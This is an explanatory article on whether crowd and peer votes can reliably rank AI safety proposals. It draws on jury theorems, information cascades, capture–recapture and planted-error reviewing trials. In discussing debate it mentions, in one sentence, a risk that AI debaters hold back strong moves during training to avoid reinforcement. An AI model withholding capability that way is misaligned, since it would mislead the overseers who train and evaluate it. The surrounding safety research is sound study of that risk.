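# Reliability of Crowd and Peer Voting for Ranking Technical Safety Proposals

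## What is ranked, and what a reliable ranking would mean

A technical safety proposal is a written plan, method or research agenda for making an AI system safe. People have to judge it before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Researchers present proposals in papers, forum posts and grant applications. Most readers cannot check many of them in detail, so websites, forums and review panels rank them. Some people write critiques (claims that a proposal has a particular strength or weakness), others vote, and the votes determine the ranking. The ranking is a useful shortcut for readers and funders if it reflects something they care about.

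The most important question is usually whether a proposal has a serious flaw. A flaw is a defect that would make the proposal fail at its goal, whether or not anyone has noticed it. A proposal with no critiques may be sound, or nobody may have read it closely.

### Two proposals

Some proposals, such as alignment midtraining, make predictions that an experiment can refute today. Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want, but these examples cannot cover every situation the model will meet. Midtraining adds a stage between the two, in which the model trains on many documents about the principles it should follow. Developers hope these principles will guide the model in situations the examples don't cover.

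Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested alignment midtraining in a fictional world where a model picks ships for trade routes. They trained the model on 190 million tokens (word fragments) about a charter of rules for dispatchers, mixed with general text. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which obeying the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the charter and profit favoured different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, that figure fell to 13%. The two versions looked much the same in ordinary chat tests, where both could recall the charter and endorsed it. The team worked from public descriptions of midtraining, and AI companies may do it differently, so the result does not rule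 out every form of it. But it is strong evidence against the idea that midtraining can make up for small mistakes in later training.

Training by debate is a harder case. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. This is meant to make honesty the winning strategy even on questions the judge could not have answered alone. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what would have to be true for this training to make a slightly superhuman research system trustworthy. The systems must not hold back strong moves during training to keep those moves from being reinforced. Human judges must not make systematic errors. And a debater must not be able to win with an "obfuscated argument", a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find with any feasible amount of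 computation. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument based on debate.

Researchers can test parts of the debate proposal now. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave people pairs of statements about science and technology, one true and one false. The judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate between two AI systems and 57.6% of the time afterwards. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve. This is encouraging for debate, though 57.6% is not far above chance. The experiment also used existing models that had not trained on debate, and questions with known answers. If debate fails because very capable systems learn to win with obfuscated arguments, the failure might show only in systems much more capable than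 the ones tested.

A site that ranks proposals has to place both kinds in one list.

### How votes become an order

Crowd ranking has five steps, and sites differ in how they carry out each of them.

1. People choose which proposals to read, often from a list that the site has already sorted.
2. Some of the readers write critiques.
3. Other people vote, either on the proposals directly or on the critiques.
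4. The site weights the votes. Many sites use karma, the net votes that a user has received, so that a popular user's vote counts for more.
5. The site adds up the weighted votes and sorts the proposals by the total.

On AI-Plans, a site that ranks plans for AI alignment, people vote on the critiques. A plan's score is the sum of the scores of its strength critiques minus the sum of the scores of its vulnerability critiques. In symbols, if user *u* has weight *w* and casts a vote *v* of +1 or −1 on a critique *c*, a scheme of this type computes

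$$V(c) = \sum_u w_u\, v_{u,c} \qquad\qquad \text{score} = \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{strengths}} V(c) \;-\; \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{weaknesses}} V(c)$$

Suppose one critique identifies a fatal flaw in a proposal and earns 10 points, while three critiques praise minor strengths and earn 4 points each. The proposal scores 12 − 10 = 2, so it ranks above a proposal that has no critiques and scores 0. The flaw's severity affects the score only through the votes that the first critique received.

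Before a flaw can affect the total, somebody also has to open the proposal, notice the flaw and write it down, and then enough voters have to recognise that the critique is right. No voting rule can fix a low detection rate, because voters cannot upvote a critique that nobody wrote.

### What a voter might mean

An upvote on a proposal can mean at least four things: that it is correct, that it is important, that it is well written, or that the voter agrees with its outlook. A proposal often merits a vote on one of these grounds but not another. For example, a clear account of a plan that cannot work may deserve upvotes for its writing, and a paper on a central problem may deserve attention even though its solution fails. Some forums now have separate votes for approving of a comment and agreeing with it, although their users dispute whether an agreement vote measures truth or just popularity.

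The same ambiguity arises when people read expert surveys carelessly. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate areas of AI safety research from a list of 105. The specialists scored each area they rated on importance (whether solving it would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm) and tractability (whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress), and the researchers multiplied the two averages. The top area, on how new abilities emerge as models grow, got 5.00 for importance from three people and 4.25 for tractability from four. The researchers acknowledge that these samples are small. Even with hundreds of raters, the ranking would not measure whether a given proposal works, because an expert could put an area first while believing that every existing proposal in it is broken.

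Alignment researchers discussed this distinction in *Review AI Alignment posts*, a thread about using the LessWrong Review (a yearly vote on older posts at the forum LessWrong) for alignment research. One participant suggested a review form that would ask first how important the work is, then whether its details are sound. This person had the impression that the forums produce many comments on importance but few on the details. Another researcher doubted that reviewers would catch problems, since they would need to reason better than the authors. A third replied that reviewers only need to make *different* mistakes from the authors, not fewer. The second researcher accepted this point but still did not expect reviewers to find the problems.

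We can't judge a ranking until we decide what it should measure. For safety, the standard that matters is freedom from serious flaws. A ranking can fail that standard even when no voter did anything wrong, if the voters were answering a different question.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated reviews of the same proposals, whether by different reviewers or the same ones, give the same ranking. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* distinguishes agreement between different reviewers of one application from a single reviewer's consistency over time. Most research on peer review examines agreement between reviewers, which *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) defines as the extent to which independent reviews of the same document agree.

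Validity is how closely a ranking matches what it is meant to measure, which here is freedom from serious flaws. Checking validity requires ground truth, an independent way of knowing which proposals have flaws. Evaluators can then calculate the detection rate (the share of known flaws that a reviewer or group reports) and count false positives (reported flaws that are not flaws).

Studies usually express both reliability and validity as a correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they show no such pattern, and −1 means one falls exactly as the other rises. As a rough guide from medicine, *Raiders of the Lost Correlation* labels values below 0.3 poor, 0.3 to 0.5 fair, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and anything higher very strong, regardless of sign.

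Low reliability limits validity. If the disagreement between two similar panels is random noise, neither panel's scores can correlate with the truth more strongly than the square root of the correlation between the panels. For example, if the panels' scores correlate at 0.36, each panel's correlation with the truth can be at most 0.6. But high reliability does not guarantee validity. Suppose two panels each review the same four proposals and rank them from fewest reported flaws to most. If both panels report exactly the same flaws, their rankings will match, even if they both missed the same serious flaws.

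| Proposal | Rank, panel 1 | Rank, panel 2 | Real flaws | Real flaws reported | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The correlation between the panels' rankings is 1. The correlation between their ranking and freedom from flaws is −1, with the worst proposal ranked first and the only sound one last. Their detection rate is two flaws out of six, and four of their six reports are false positives.

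Reviewers with the same training, sources or blind spots make correlated errors, and the resulting agreement looks just like reliability. For example, proposal A may use vocabulary that both panels know and like, while D comes from another field and looks wrong to anyone who hasn't learned its notation. A third panel from the same community would probably produce the same ranking and make everyone more confident in it.

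Measuring equipment has the same problem. *A Systematic Review of Statistical Methods Used to Test for Reliability*, which covers medical instruments, warns that a reliable instrument does not necessarily measure the true value. It includes a data set in which two rounds of measurement correlate at 0.98 even though their values are far apart. Some systematic errors of this sort are harmless in a ranking. If a panel marks every proposal two points too low, the order stays the same. Errors that favour some proposals over others, such as a taste for polished writing, are the damaging ones.

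### Why ground truth is scarce

The operators of a real site could fill in the ranks and the number of reports in that table, but not the column of real flaws, so they could not tell which reports are false positives.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why the column is so hard to fill. Researchers really want to know whether a system takes harmful actions once people rely on it, but they cannot safely collect that evidence. Instead, they study proxies such as tests of honesty, deliberately misaligned models, probes of a model's internals and trials on weaker systems, and then judge how much these reveal about how the system would behave in use. Other sciences also make bad judgements, but later experiments tend to expose them. In alignment, a mistaken verdict of "safe" could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone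 finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues add that researchers can for now test their solutions reliably only on models weaker than humans, and that the solutions may stop working beyond that level. Their paper is mainly about research done by AI, but this part of the argument applies equally to proposals that humans write.

Some proposals are harder to evaluate than others. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. For some work, they only need to check whether a number went up. For what he calls normal science, they can use experiments or mathematical proof. For conceptual research, they have to think and argue, and the answer is not available when they must reach a view. Carlsmith counts the early work on debate as conceptual, but notes that research can leave this category as better AI systems make it possible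 to test ideas that were once purely theoretical. Researchers can already test midtraining by experiment. They can test debate only in part, and its safety depends on the part they still can't test.

Experiments also provide better ground truth about a proposal's flaws than about its safety. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends stress tests, in which a team picks an assumption behind a safety plan and tries to break it. It cautions that such tests are better at establishing vulnerabilities than at guaranteeing alignment, because there may be an attack that nobody thought to try. Over time, then, experiments confirm flaws in some proposals but show hardly any to be flawless. This makes false positives especially hard to count, because when a critic reports a flaw that no experiment has confirmed, the critic may be wrong or the flaw may be real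 but not yet demonstrated.

### Four substitutes

Researchers who want to check a ranking anyway have to use a stand-in for ground truth. The four main stand-ins are easier to get for journal papers, grant applications and programming advice than for safety proposals.

The most controlled method is the planted error, a known mistake that an experimenter puts into a document to see whether reviewers find it. It gives an exact detection rate for the planted mistakes. It is less useful for measuring false positives, because a reported mistake that wasn't planted may still be real. Planted mistakes may also be easier to spot than natural ones. Bowkis and colleagues propose a version for safety research, in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers and another team uses AI assistance to try to catch them.

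Specialists can also establish the flaws. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that are easy for experts to check but hard for non-experts, so that the non-experts can be scored against the experts' verdicts. This works well when the specialists can prove a flaw exists, for instance by running code to show that it is insecure. It works less well when they can only offer an opinion, and worse still if they share the crowd's blind spots.

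Later judgement means asking again after a year or more, as the LessWrong Review does, when people have had time to use an idea or see it fail. But many of the later voters may have voted the first time too, and if no decisive test has happened in between, they have only thought about the idea for longer.

Finally, someone can carry out a proposal and measure the result. Of the four, this comes closest to what a ranking of proposals is supposed to predict. But results exist only for the proposals that somebody chose to carry out, and a sound plan can fail because a team executed it badly. For a proposal like debate, a good result in today's models would also leave open whether the method still works in the much more capable systems its designers intended it for.

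## What probability theory says about pooling votes and critiques

We can use probability theory to calculate how good a ranking would be if reviewers were right a given share of the time and their mistakes overlapped to a given degree. This calculation doesn't require ground truth, but it can't identify the flawed proposals. The results undermine some common reasons for trusting a large vote.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

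The classic argument for trusting a crowd comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, such as whether a proposal has a fatal flaw. Condorcet made two assumptions:

- Competence: every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is above 1/2.
- Independence: learning that one voter is right does not change the probability that another is right.

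If both hold, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1. For an odd number of voters *n*, it is

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With 11 voters who are each right with probability 0.6, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 such voters, the figure is about 98%. But if each voter is usually wrong, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. When the probability is 0.4, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%.

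Sensible voters can have a *p* of 0.4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who are usually right can still be wrong more often than not about a particular kind of case, such as a trial in which an honest-looking witness is lying. A proposal with a well-hidden flaw is a case of this kind. Most readers will think it is sound, so asking more of them makes the wrong verdict more likely.

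Sites that rank proposals often use scores instead of yes-or-no votes, and a similar result applies to averages. If reviewers' estimates are independent and correct on average, their mean converges on the true value. The encyclopedia calls the requirement that estimates be correct on average essential but suspicious. If reviewers tend to overrate fluent writing, for example, averaging more scores will reduce the random noise but not the bias.

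### What shared errors do to a large vote

Secret ballots stop voters from influencing each other, but they don't make votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters usually share evidence, concepts and methods, any of which can lead many of them to the same mistake.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the damage. If the correlation between any two voters' errors is *r*, then *n* voters carry about as much information as

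$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 votes are worth about 9. A thousand votes are worth 9.9, and no number of votes is worth more than 1/*r*, which is 10. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived similar limits for people who give numerical estimates instead of votes.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates accuracy from this effective number. When each voter is right with probability 0.6, 100 independent voters produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. A correlation of 0.1 between voters lowers this to about 73%, and adding more voters can't raise it above about 74%.

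Shared evidence that is occasionally misleading is enough to produce a correlation of 0.1 between voters. Suppose the evidence points the right way for 80% of proposals, and each voter judges these correctly with probability 0.7. For the other 20% the evidence is misleading, and each voter is right with probability 0.3. A voter is then right 62% of the time overall, and the correlation between two voters is about 0.11. A very large crowd gets nearly all of the first group right and nearly all of the others wrong, so its accuracy approaches 80%. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a general version of this result, in which larger groups do better, but the evidence their members share limits their accuracy however large they get.

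This pattern of errors is bad for a safety ranking because the 20% are the proposals whose flaws this community is worst at spotting.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the effect of correlated errors in a panel of nine AI models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other, and Kohli scored them against the majority answer of 100 human annotators. On the main data set, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Giving more weight to the more accurate models raised accuracy on this data set by only 0.2 percentage points. Weighting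 votes by karma would likewise help little if high-karma users make the same errors as other users.

Humans did better in Kohli's study, which estimated that ten human answers were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones across three data sets. That implies correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. These figures probably understate how much people's errors overlap, because the answer key was the annotators' own majority, so any mistake that most of them shared counted as correct. Comparing sentences is also very different from assessing a safety proposal, so the figures show only that correlations of this size occur.

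A correlated panel may still be better than a single judge. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes 21 AI judges of e-commerce data that were worth only about 2.6 independent votes but together beat every individual judge. In Kohli's tests, however, the best single judge matched or beat the panel. The outcome depends partly on how much better the best judge is than the rest, and a site without ground truth has trouble identifying its best judge.

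Correlation can also make unanimous approval weaker evidence of quality. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) considers committees whose members' judgements are more strongly correlated when the option is bad. Unanimous approval in such a committee can result from a shared mistake. Intuitively, independent reviewers of a good proposal will often include at least one who objects by chance, while reviewers who have all missed the same flaw have nothing to object to.

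### Finding a flaw and voting on it

Voting works badly for detecting something that most people miss. Suppose a proposal has a subtle flaw, and each of 10 independent reviewers notices it with probability 0.2. (This number is only an illustration. Experiments with planted errors measure real detection rates.) The probability that at least one reviewer notices is

$$1-(1-0.2)^{10} \approx 0.89$$

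The probability that six or more notice the flaw, enough for a majority, is about 0.006. Someone in the group very probably knows about the flaw, but the majority will almost certainly vote without knowing about it.

Averaging scores has much the same result. Suppose reviewers who miss the flaw give the proposal 8 out of 10, and those who see it give 2. On average, two in ten reviewers see it, so the mean score is 6.8. A sound but less exciting proposal that everyone rates at 6.5 would rank lower. With 10 reviewers, there is about a 32% chance that three or more notice the flaw, which puts the flawed proposal below the sound one. With 100 reviewers, the chance that the flawed proposal ranks below the sound one is only about 9%. Adding reviewers therefore makes the ranking more reliable but less valid, even though it also makes it nearly certain that somebody has found the flaw.

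Rejecting a proposal because of any single objection would also reject sound proposals, since reviewers sometimes report flaws that aren't there. If each of 10 reviewers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly reporting a fatal flaw, a sound proposal will receive at least one such report 65% of the time. Collecting every objection is a good way to find flaws, but somebody then has to work out which objections are right.

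### When one finder can persuade the rest

Supporters of open critique reasonably reply that voters don't need to find the flaw themselves. If one reviewer finds it and explains it clearly, the others can check the explanation and change their votes. In the example above, the two reviewers who typically see the flaw need to persuade only one more to push the average score below 6.5.

The reply holds when a flaw is much easier to check than to find. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a simple formula for how much a check is worth. If readers accept a correct critique with probability *β* and a wrong one with probability *α*, then

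$$\text{odds that an accepted critique is right} = \text{odds beforehand} \times \frac{\beta}{\alpha}$$

Suppose one in three critiques that allege a fatal flaw is correct (odds of 1 to 2). If readers accept 90% of the correct critiques and 10% of the wrong ones, the odds that an accepted critique is correct rise to 9 to 2, or about 82%. If they accept 60% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones, the probability rises only from about 33% to about 38%.

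Mathematical errors and working attacks belong near the favourable end. A critic of alignment midtraining can publish an experiment like the one by Baines and colleagues, and doubters can rerun it. But a critic who thinks debate will fail in systems far more capable than today's cannot demonstrate this. Readers then have to weigh one argument against another, and their *β* and *α* may be close.

Aksu also assumes that the checkers' errors are independent of the author's, given whether the answer is right. Readers who share the author's blind spots may reject a correct critique for the same reason the author made the mistake.

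In practice, the finder also has to be willing to post the critique. Earlier voters have to come back, read it and change their votes. And the site's scoring rule has to let one decisive objection outweigh several minor compliments.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion usually improves people's votes because they learn about evidence and perspectives they lacked. It makes their votes less independent, but that loss can be worth accepting if each voter becomes more competent. But discussion also spreads misleading evidence and gives bad opinion leaders an audience. Voters could rank a sound proposal too low because of a persuasive but false critique, or a flawed one too high because of a persuasive but false rebuttal.

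### Information cascades

Visible vote counts let people learn from each other without explanations. This can go wrong even if everyone is rational and wants the right answer. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how with a simple model of information cascades. A cascade occurs when a person's best choice, after seeing what others did, is to copy them regardless of their own evidence.

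In a forum version of their model, a proposal is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Readers arrive one at a time, and each forms a private impression that is right with probability *p*, say 0.6. Each then votes publicly for whichever verdict looks more likely, and tosses a coin if they look equally likely.

1. Ana arrives first. She has only her own impression, so she votes according to it. Suppose she upvotes.
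2. Ben can tell from her vote that Ana's impression was good. If his is good too, he upvotes. If his is bad, the two impressions cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he also upvotes.
3. Chloe sees two upvotes. Ana's impression was certainly good and Ben's probably was. Even if Chloe's own impression is bad, the proposal is now about 53% likely to be sound, so she upvotes.
4. Dev realises that Chloe would have upvoted whatever she thought, so he learns nothing from her vote. He is in the same position that she was, and upvotes as well. So does everyone after him.

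If Ana and Ben had voted in opposite directions, their votes would have cancelled out and Chloe would have been in Ana's position. But this can't go on for long. After 10 readers, the probability that no cascade has started is below 0.1%. The probability that the cascade ends up on the right verdict approaches

$$\frac{p(1+p)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

For *p* = 0.6 this is about 63%, which is hardly better than one person's private impression. More votes don't improve it, because hundreds of upvotes in the cascade may contain only the information that Ana and Ben had. A secret ballot of 101 equally well-informed readers would be right 98% of the time.

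Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a cascade can start even if readers see only the difference between the numbers of votes for and against, which many forums display as a post's score. In their model, a lead of two votes starts a cascade.

In the model, having experts vote early makes cascades worse. If the best-informed person votes first and everyone knows it, the next reader defers to them immediately, and the cascade contains one person's information instead of two. Well-informed people should vote late, since they are more likely to trust their own evidence and break a mistaken cascade. The researchers concede that it is hard to see how this order would arise on its own.

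Cascades are also fragile because they rest on so little information. One new piece of public evidence can make readers consult their own impressions again, even if it is slightly weaker than one reader's private impression. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that, with *p* = 0.75, about 81% of cascades are correct after 1,000 people. The figure rises to 86% if an average of one piece of public evidence appears during that time, and to 98% if an average of ten appear.

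Written critiques have an advantage over votes because they can reveal why someone made a decision, not only what they decided. When people in the model see each other's evidence as well as their decisions, a long enough run of contrary evidence always reverses a mistaken consensus. A site that shows critiques more prominently than vote totals should therefore be less prone to cascades, provided that people read the critiques.

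Real forums differ from the model in ways that could weaken the effect. Readers can abstain, so someone with a bad impression of a popular post may move on without voting. The model also allows only two kinds of vote. With a continuous range of actions, behaviour generally converges on the right one, since a reader who gives a proposal 7 instead of 8 still reveals some private doubt. But later theory has mostly kept the pessimistic conclusion. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews models in which cascades lead to poor pooling of information and inaccurate decisions. Experiments are needed to measure how closely real voters follow a visible count.

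### Estimating the flaws nobody found

A proposal's critics can list the flaws they found, but a reader also wants to know how many the critics missed. Biologists have a similar problem when they count animals, so they catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If most of the second batch are already marked, the population is probably small. Software engineers have adapted this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many defects remain in a document after several people have inspected it.

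Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws in a proposal, another reviewer working separately finds 10, and 6 flaws are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that this person detects about half of all flaws. If 10 is half, there are about 20. In general, with lists of length *n*₁ and *n*₂ and an overlap of *m*,

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

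Together the two reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain unseen.

The reviewers may differ in skill, but the calculation assumes that they work independently and that every flaw is equally easy for a given reviewer to find. In practice, some flaws are harder to find than others. If a proposal has 10 obvious flaws, which each reviewer finds with probability 0.9, and 20 subtle ones, which each finds with probability 0.1, then each reviewer finds 11 on average, and about 8.3 are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 15. The reviewers have found about 14 different flaws, so the formula implies that about one remains, when the actual number is about 16.

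The estimate is too low because the large overlap comes from the obvious flaws and makes both reviewers look thorough. The problem is worse when neither reviewer can notice a certain type of flaw, because those flaws appear in neither list and no formula applied to the lists can reveal them.

Other problems push the estimate up. Two reviewers may describe the same flaw in different words, and if nobody notices the match, the overlap looks too small. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares this to a problem in ecology, where errors in genetic samples create "ghost" animals that nobody recaptures. False positives would have a similar effect, since two reviewers are less likely to invent the same flaw than to find the same real one. Critics of safety proposals write in prose and often disagree about what counts as a flaw, so both problems could be serious.

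*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2000) compares the method's estimates with the actual number of defects, using data from real inspections of requirements documents. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, they could be far too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also attributes underestimates to assumptions that real inspections don't meet. It proposes correcting for this with a factor based on past experience, which would be hard to calculate in a field with few confirmed flaws.

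Briand and colleagues recommend a version called the jackknife, which allows for some defects being easier to find than others. In its simplest form for two reviewers, it takes the number of different defects they found and adds half the number that only one of them reported. For the lists of 12 and 10 this gives 16 + 5 = 21. For the proposal with 20 subtle flaws it gives about 16, far below the true 30. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, found that most evaluations favoured the jackknife, but that the field still needed experience of using it in practice.

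Some results are more encouraging. El Emam and Laitenberger (2001), in *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors*, simulated code inspections and found that a capture-recapture model that allows for inspectors of different ability led to better decisions than never inspecting a document twice. But this was a simulation, and the method worked well when its assumptions held. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, point out that earlier evaluations used documents with a known number of defects, and argue that researchers should also test the method on naturally occurring defects before real projects rely on it.

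Once someone has removed duplicates and false reports, a high estimate of unseen flaws in a safety proposal is a reason to keep looking. A low estimate is only weak evidence that few flaws remain, especially if the reviewers have similar backgrounds. A site using capture–recapture would have to collect private lists from several reviewers before any of them could read the others' critiques. In a public thread, a reader who sees that someone has already reported a flaw has little reason to report it again, so the overlap between critics shrinks and the estimate becomes far too high.

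## Experiments with deliberately planted errors

The calculations above used an assumed probability of 0.2 that a reviewer notices a subtle flaw. Experimenters have measured real detection rates by planting errors in medical papers given to human reviewers and, in 2026, in papers from several fields given to AI reviewers.

### The BMJ trial

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tested reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. They took three published papers, each describing a randomised controlled trial (a study that assigns participants to groups by chance) of ways to organise clinical work. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and put nine major and five minor errors into each paper. They then randomly assigned about 600 reviewers to a day-long workshop, a self-taught training package or no training. Everyone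 was to review the first paper before the training, the second two or three months after it, and the third about six months later.

The reviewers missed most of the errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues report that the study had 607 participants, who found an average of 2.58 major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 (30%) in the second and 3.0 (33%) in the third. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. It gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, which suggests that many reviewers found one error or none while others found four or more.

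In all three papers, reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a defect in how the study divided its participants into groups. They were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors, but only temporarily. On the second paper, the untrained group found 2.13 major errors on average, the workshop group 2.96 and the self-taught group 3.14, so the better course helped people find about one more error out of nine. On the third paper, the differences were slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for how well people had done at the start. Participants had expected a larger benefit. Of the workshop attendees who gave an opinion, 81% thought their reviews would improve.

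These counts may understate what the reviewers noticed. Schroter and colleagues point out that some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn the paper. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, reports doing this in an earlier BMJ test. Richard Smith, the journal's former editor, had written that none of the 300 reviewers in that test found more than five of the paper's eight errors, and Greenhalgh and Wells replied to him in letters to *Times Higher Education*. As one of the 300, Greenhalgh had listed three fatal flaws, told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if anyone wanted a fuller list, but nobody asked for one.

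An experimenter who counts the errors a reviewer finds would give Greenhalgh's review a low score, although her verdict was right. Stopping early is still a problem on a public site, because people who want to repair a proposal or estimate how many flaws remain need the whole list.

Other features of the trial, by contrast, raised the average number of errors found. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer of its major errors than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67), so the later averages come from a somewhat better group. Some participants also realized that the errors were deliberate, so they looked harder.

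### A good result hides errors

The number of errors a reviewer finds also depends on factors unrelated to the errors. *Journal bias*, a report in Science News, describes an experiment that the surgeon Seth Leopold presented at a congress on peer review. His team invented a trial comparing two antibiotic treatments for joint and spine surgery and wrote two versions of the paper, one in which one treatment worked better and one in which neither did. The versions were otherwise identical and contained the same five subtle errors. The team sent one version or the other to reviewers at two orthopaedic journals, who knew that a test paper might arrive within the year but not when.

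Reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the version that reported no difference and 0.41 in the version that reported a positive result. They scored the methods section higher in the positive version (8.24 against 7.53), although it was identical in both. About 97% recommended publishing the positive version, compared with about 80% for the no-difference version. The gap was larger at one journal (98% against 71%) than at the other journal (97% against 90%), where it could have been due to chance.

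A welcome conclusion roughly halved the detection rate, from 17% to 8%. This is an example of how reviewers can make correlated errors just by liking the same kind of conclusion, without sharing any false belief about the subject. A safety proposal that promises a solution might get the same easy reading, though surgeons judging antibiotics are very different from a forum judging alignment plans.

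Language can have a similar effect. Science News also reports a much older study by Povl Riis, a former editor of the Danish Medical Journal, and his colleagues. Scandinavian reviewers received a paper either in English or in their own language. They rated the English version as stronger and more often missed the errors planted in it.

### Twelve AI reviewers

AI systems can review many versions of the same paper without remembering the previous one, so experimenters can vary the type and severity of the errors much more systematically. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 new preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They made one clean copy of each paper and three altered ones. An altered copy normally held four errors, one of each of these types:

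- Citations: from a slightly misquoted value to a reversal of what the cited paper concluded.
- Numerics: from a mismatch in the second decimal place to percentages that add up to more than 100.
- Mathematics: from a wrong sign on a minor term to an equation whose units make no sense.
- General: from a typo to an abstract that contradicts the body of the paper.

Each type of error came in subtle, clear and blatant forms. Three AI models from different companies then judged whether each review had reported each error. A human checked these judgements for only one paper.

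Six of the twelve systems were single calls to a language model, with three models each given either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of detailed instructions. Two more used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which got similar short and long prompts but could also run programs and fetch papers. Three were reviewing systems that other groups had made public. The last was the team's own system, Skepthical, which runs code to check numbers, uses algebra software to check equations, and reads the cited papers to check citations. The table gives the percentage of errors that each of seven systems detected, with astrophysics before the slash and machine learning after it.

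| System | Citations | Numerics | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 60 / 64 |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 9 / 16 | 42 / 42 | 19 / 24 | 44 / 56 | 29 / 34 |
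| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 4 | 1 / 2 |

GPT-5.5 found about five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro when both were given the same one-sentence request. With the same model and tools, Claude Code's detection rate roughly doubled when it was given a long prompt instead of a short one. In the astrophysics runs, Claude Code with the short prompt read each paper and replied, while with the long prompt it also wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the papers' numbers.

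OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine learning conferences, found almost none of the planted errors, even in machine learning papers. Its size may be the main reason, but the result is still a reason not to judge a reviewer by whether its output looks like a review.

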